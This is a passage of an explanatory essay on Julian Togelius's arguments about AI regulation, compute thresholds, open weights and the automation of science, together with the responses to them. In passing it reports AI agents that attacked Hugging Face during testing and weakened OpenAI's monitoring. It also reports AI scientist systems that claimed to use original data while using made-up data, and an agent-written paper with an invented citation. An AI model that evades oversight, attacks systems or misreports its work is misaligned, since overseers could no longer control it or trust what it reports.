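Togelius was arguing against limits on a model's number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Developers could indeed dodge such a limit by linking several small models. It is harder to dodge a compute threshold, which triggers legal requirements based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, whatever the method. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and the developer has extra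 duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

A good personal graphics card does around 10^14 operations a second. Training a model up to the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations on one card would take 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years. Togelius would answer that people could pool their machines. Ten thousand cards running at full speed would take just under four months. In practice they would take far longer, because home internet connections are too slow for the constant data exchange that training requires. Somebody would also have to recruit ten thousand owners without attracting notice.

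Any method can run on personal computers in principle, but the conclusion about surveillance holds only if this is also true in practice. An authority looking for the largest training runs can check data centers and leave laptops alone. Advanced chips come from a handful of companies, as Togelius stressed in 2020. In that respect, the most advanced AI resembles enriched uranium more than he acknowledges.

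His alternative of regulating products also has a gap, because a law that applies only to products would not cover dangerous tests. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during OpenAI's own testing.

### Where falling costs favor Togelius

A threshold that exempts personal computers today may not exempt them for long, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and chips keep getting faster.

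Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability fell tenfold a year. After three years it would have fallen a thousandfold, cutting the 3,200 years on a single graphics card to a little over three. Regulators would then have to lower the threshold until it covered computers in people's homes, or accept that the law only delays the spread of each capability. Delay can still be useful if it gives people time to test new models and prepare for them. But keeping a capability out of private hands permanently would eventually require something like the monitoring that Togelius fears.

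Open weights make this more urgent. When a developer releases a model's learned numbers, anyone can download them, and anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model without having to train one. Several Chinese labs release capable models this way. Rules about future training runs can't affect copies that people already have.

### Making every expensive model public

In August 2025 Togelius proposed a law of his own, as a thought experiment. Developers would have to immediately publish every model that cost more than a set amount to train, and he suggested a million dollars as the cutoff. They would release the weights, the code for running the model and full details of the training, perhaps with the data. His main argument is a moral one, that everybody should own the models because they learned from "most of humanity's cultural output".

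He also thinks safety advocates should love the idea, because no company would spend billions on a model that its competitors could use the same day, and the race between developers would slow down. Outsiders could look for security flaws, as they do with other open-source software. The United States could start alone, and he expects China would sign an agreement because its leading developers publish their best models anyway. He doesn't expect any of this to happen.

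This is hard to reconcile with the demand in 2023 to ban all regulation of large models. A limit on training costs is close to a compute threshold, and a developer could try to avoid it by splitting one expensive model into several cheaper ones, as Togelius said of parameter limits. It would also apply to far smaller models than the EU's rule does. If an hour on a data-center chip costs $2 and the chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a million dollars buys about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the EU's figure. A personal graphics card would take more than 200 years to do that many operations.

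Togelius would rely on financial incentives instead of surveillance. A company that hides its model can't sell access to it, so it would waste the money it spent on training. He would also make developers of closed models liable for the harm their models do, while liability for open models would stay with whoever sells access. These incentives would work on businesses that sell to the public but would do little about an army, or a company that keeps its best model for its own research. Togelius acknowledges that the economic argument holds only as far as a business depends on selling access.

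If liability and the wish to sell can enforce publication, they can also enforce safety tests. A government could refuse to let a company sell access to an untested model, or make it pay more when such a model causes harm. Togelius's proposal therefore undercuts his earlier claim that an effective law must require monitoring of personal computers.

The main safety objection to the proposal is that nobody can recall released weights, even if the model turns out to be good at designing viruses, and that users can train away its tendency to refuse. Togelius answers that the best open models were already only three to six months behind the best closed ones, and that models contain "no actual new knowledge", because the information in them is also available elsewhere, typically in the scientific literature.

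The first half of this answer is reasonable for an ordinary model, though a few months can matter a great deal to people who have to fix a security flaw before attackers find it. The second half is wrong about some systems. Swoboda and colleagues describe a system that researchers built to find medicines and then used to find poisons. It generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. Even when all the facts are in a library, a model can combine them and guide a beginner through the steps. Togelius now concedes that agents are skilled at coding, and that skill is more useful to an attacker than papers about computer security.

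### Kokotajlo's defense of regulation

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has defended regulation against a related argument by the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Tabarrok argues that governments care little about harm abroad or after the next election, and a great deal about military power. He says they regulated nuclear technology strictly, which led to an arms race and a stagnant nuclear power industry, and he thinks the same could happen with AI.

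In the comments under Tabarrok's post, Kokotajlo replied that people who want to regulate AI know that regulation often goes wrong. They want to try anyway because they think worlds without it are "even more doomed". Richard Ngo, another commenter, objected that some of the strictest proposals could themselves cause an existential catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe. Kokotajlo answered that surgery also often goes badly, but doctors still operate on patients who would probably die without it.

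The surgery comparison is convincing only to someone who already thinks the danger from AI is grave. Togelius sees "no credible existential threat", so for him even a small risk of tyranny is too much. Ngo's position is more awkward for both sides, because he takes extinction seriously but still fears the measures meant to prevent it.

The proposed laws differ in how much monitoring they would require. Kokotajlo generally opposes regulation and worries that big companies will capture it. But at a minimum, he wants developers to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody can build AGI in secret. He also wants them to publish what goals and constraints their AIs are supposed to have, and why anyone should believe the AIs have them. These rules would apply to companies and require no monitoring of personal computers. His most ambitious proposal is to allow AGI research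 only in a United Nations project, whose member countries would vote on each major training run. Enforcing this would require checking that nobody was doing such research elsewhere, and the cheaper training becomes, the more computers would have to be checked.

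## His later warnings about human agency, and the reaction on LessWrong

Until 2025, Togelius mostly argued that people who expected a superintelligence were confused. That August, he began to ask what life would be like if they were right about what AI could do. He disliked the prospect even if AI killed no one.

### Two posts in August 2025

*AI Allergy* is mainly a complaint about how people talk about AI. Togelius is tired of hype on LinkedIn and of "singularity true believers" on Twitter, who think superintelligence will soon make work unnecessary and people immortal. He writes that they may have a religious need for a grand transformation ("The Rapture, essentially") or a financial reason to preach one, or they may be correct. If they are correct, he argues, there would be no point in getting good at anything, and a society in which people do things for each other would end. He concludes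 that anyone who really believes in AGI has a moral duty to stop working on it.

Togelius says he doesn't know which view is right. He guesses that AI will probably turn out to be a "normal technology", because writing, gunpowder, the printing press and electricity took decades or more to have their effects, and society was still there afterwards. He also guesses that the AI companies' share prices will crash, which he looks forward to. An undated NYU note, *Why the Game Industry Is Insulated from a Potential AI Crash*, quotes him as saying that even if AI development stopped today, people would need at least 10 years, and probably 20, to work out how best to use what they already have.

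People did tend to adopt earlier technologies slowly. Togelius expects readers to object that AI is different, and answers that the earlier technologies also differed from each other. They did, but none of them, including the printing press, could write a book or do research. How much AI resembles them depends on how much of the thinking it takes over, which is the point in dispute.

Four days later he compared two science fiction utopias. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent AIs called Minds, "a million times as intelligent" as the citizens, run nearly everything. People live as long as they like and spend their time on hobbies, games and each other. In Star Trek's Federation, computers are also extremely capable, but humans use them as tools, make the decisions and depend on each other's expertise. Togelius would choose the Federation. He says the Culture's citizens are like children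 in a kindergarten whose teachers keep telling them their Lego builds are amazing.

One of his reasons is that he wants to live in a world where interesting stories can happen. This is a poor test, since wars and plagues also make good stories. His better reason is that people need to have a real effect on the world if the meaning of life is at least partly to develop their abilities and do something that matters. But a citizen of the Culture who cooks for friends has a real effect on them, so this argument is strongest for people with larger ambitions.

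A future in which people could never again govern themselves or discover anything might well count as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died, though Togelius doesn't make this connection. He wants laws and customs about the use of AI, like those for cars, cameras and guns, but doesn't call for a halt to its development.

### The protest at NeurIPS

In December 2025 Togelius attended a panel on AI for science at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. By his account, the panelists were discussing how to replace humans at every level of the scientific process. He stood up and told them that this was evil. He said that the room was full of young researchers who loved their work, and that the panelists planned to take away a key source of meaning in their lives.

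He described the exchange the next day in *Please, don't automate science!*, where he distinguished "weak science automation", in which humans keep important roles in research, from "strong science automation", in which they are redundant. He objects only to the strong kind, and says he works on some of the methods that people use to automate science.

Some people who approached him afterwards thought strong automation was impossible, or too far off to discuss. Togelius hopes they are right but sees no harm in discussing it early. Others told him it was coming like a train, whether anyone wanted it or not, which he calls "a remarkably cowardly argument". He compares AI to a truck instead, and thinks people had better grab the steering wheel.

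*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) later defended the inevitability argument, in reply to a group of mathematicians, not Togelius. It pointed out that anyone with access to the models, not just an AI company, can now use them on famous problems. Togelius is poorly placed to dismiss this, because he argued in 2023 that nobody could control which AI methods people use without spying on their computers. Universities and funders can still decide whom to hire and what to fund, which gives society some control, but probably not enough to keep everyone from automating research.

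One panelist suggested that people could do science as a hobby, much as they still play chess although computers are better at it. Togelius loves games but doesn't find playing them as meaningful as adding to human knowledge. Another panelist asked whether he would prefer the joy of doing science to a cure for cancer. He replied that humans will cure cancer eventually, and that a faster cure isn't worth it "if that means we can never do science again". His post doesn't name the panelists, and none of them seems to have responded to it publicly.

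### The argument about cancer

His answer about cancer drew the most anger. On 19 December 2025, a LessWrong user published a defense of Togelius, reporting that most responses to his tweet about the event had called him evil or something close to it. The user compared "cure cancer" to "think of the children", a goal so obviously good that mentioning it ends the discussion. The user argued that people accept a technology for the sake of a sympathetic medical case and later find that it has spread everywhere. With AI, the user wrote, they would be accepting the end of human intellectual work, and even a kind superintelligence would then keep them as healthy, immortal pets.

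Commenters replied that curing cancer is a real goal, not a pretext. They argued that measures meant to protect children often fail, whereas a cure would help people who are dying. One commenter added that the comparison with "think of the children" is backwards. People distrust that phrase because it usually introduces a ban, the commenter argued, but nobody is proposing to ban human research, while the critics of automated science do want to restrict what others can build. Another commenter would respect someone who accepted a higher risk of cancer in return for a more meaningful life, but not someone who imposed that choice on everyone else.

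Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year. If strong automation brought a complete cure even one year earlier than weak automation would, insisting on a human role could lead to millions of deaths. Togelius says a cure will come eventually, but that doesn't help people who die before it does. His defender's comparison doesn't resolve this problem either, because a goal can be a handy slogan and still be worth pursuing.

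One commenter gave a better reply, suggesting asking people whether they would accept a life without disease in which they were pampered and powerless, rather than whether scientists' job satisfaction outweighs cancer. The commenter expected this question to divide opinion far more. But they also noted that many people already do crushing work and have no control over their lives, so a world that met their material needs would be pure gain for them. Someone replied that these people also have pride and ambitions, and that they may have no safety net when warehouses buy robots.

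### Work, power and human oversight

Ten days after the LessWrong post, Togelius published *Making AI Political*, which makes a stronger argument than his appeal to meaning. He writes that democracy works partly because people can threaten to bring society to a halt by refusing to work. If machines do the work, that threat is empty. He asks how voters who contribute nothing to the economy could make the rich respect a vote for a universal basic income. This gives patients and warehouse workers, as well as scientists, reason to worry about being redundant, because a government that doesn't need people may stop looking after them.

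He still expects most jobs to change rather than disappear, as in earlier technological revolutions, but he asks whether people are willing to bet on it. He also fears the new jobs will be less fulfilling. He would rather see people work as accountants than walk dogs for "the billionaire who owns the data center that runs your life".

Togelius grants that some financial markets may already be partly outside human control, because nobody entirely understands how they function. He finds some comfort in the number of competing traders and in the human oversight that exists at least in principle. As AI takes on more complex processes, he wants laws that require qualified human oversight and keep power from becoming concentrated. Humans would have to make the decisions in certain roles and answer for the results. They might need a license to show that they understand what they oversee, and testers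 would attack the whole process to find weaknesses.

People who fear extinction could support all of this. But oversight only works if the overseers can follow what the system is doing and the system doesn't get around them, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026 when they weakened the company's monitoring. Togelius doesn't discuss that possibility. His list of further reading still includes the 2023 post against safety regulation. That post is partly compatible with his later position, because a rule about who signs off on a decision doesn't require anyone to monitor personal computers. Such a rule also wouldn't prevent strong science automation, which anyone could attempt without holding a regulated job.

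### An hour with Claude Code

One evening in May 2026, Togelius asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to invent an idea for a paper on AI in games, run the experiments and write it up in his style, without interrupting him. It took about an hour. In *Where we're at* (Togelius, 2026), he told two mailing lists of games researchers that the paper was boring and a little thin, but that he could find no major errors and thought it had a decent chance at several conferences. He asked readers to correct him if he was wrong, and said he wanted to be wrong.

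Peter Mawhorter, another games researcher, responded to the request by listing 18 serious faults in the paper and its code, then revealed that he had made up many of them to show how much an author would have to check. The real faults included an invented citation, statistical results that were nearly impossible given the paper's own table, and statements that one of its figures contradicted. Mawhorter argued that human understanding is the bottleneck in research, and that anyone who checked such a paper properly would probably save little time or even lose some.

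The experiment is better evidence that AI can get past a tired reviewer than that it can replace a scientist. Togelius proposes ending anonymous submission so that people are accountable for what they submit.

In January, he had told Undark for *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) that AI scientists made him "a little bit uneasy, because, hey, this is what I do". He said that tools that improve science are great and that "automating ourselves out of the process is terrible", but he could only ask how to get the first without the second. In the same article, the computer scientist Nihar Shah expects people to keep a role however capable AI scientists become, though he isn't sure how large it will be. Shah's team had tested two such systems and found that both sometimes seemed to run their analysis on made-up data while reporting that they had used the original.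 In a feature that NYU Tandon summarizes, Togelius warns more broadly of a society with "very little room for human excellence".

### What scientists report

Most scientists who use AI are still at the weak end of his scale. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it checking AI output. Several of the researchers work at Google, and the team recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent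 AI users.

These figures are relevant to the argument about cancer. If medical progress is limited by experiments, replacing the people who think up hypotheses won't bring a cure much closer, so for now Togelius's position would lead to fewer deaths than his critics assume. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated labs are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder. If robots could do that work too, Togelius's position would lead to more deaths.

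The survey is less reassuring about meaning. About half of the scientists said that AI encourages safer projects in their own work, and Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that people will still have to validate results "at least in the short and medium term". Checking a machine's output may be essential without being the part of research that anyone loves. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring new directions, the scientists often asked it to propose what to investigate. They usually supplied the idea themselves once they were working on a specific question. (All three researchers have ties to OpenAI.)

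### The mathematicians' declaration

The question has become urgent in mathematics, where no laboratory work slows progress. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself. They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but say that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mathematicians give students problems to develop their skills, and spend years simplifying new ideas until an undergraduate can learn them. The signatories warn that a flood of hurried AI solutions could break this process.

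The medallists don't mention Togelius, and they don't expect to become redundant. If the goal is human understanding, a proof that nobody understands doesn't achieve it, so people remain necessary whatever machines can prove. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind answered the declaration in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He predicts that its objections "will not age well", because what counts as understanding has always changed. But he also thinks it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces.

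*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) asks whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. Chess survived because people play against each other, and a stronger computer doesn't spoil a win. A theorem needs a first proof only once, so a machine that finds it first does take something away from mathematicians, as Togelius feared. Making the proof understandable to other people still contributes to human knowledge, unless machines turn out to be better at explaining too. This defense of human work is much weaker in medicine, where a drug can cure a patient even if nobody understands how it works.
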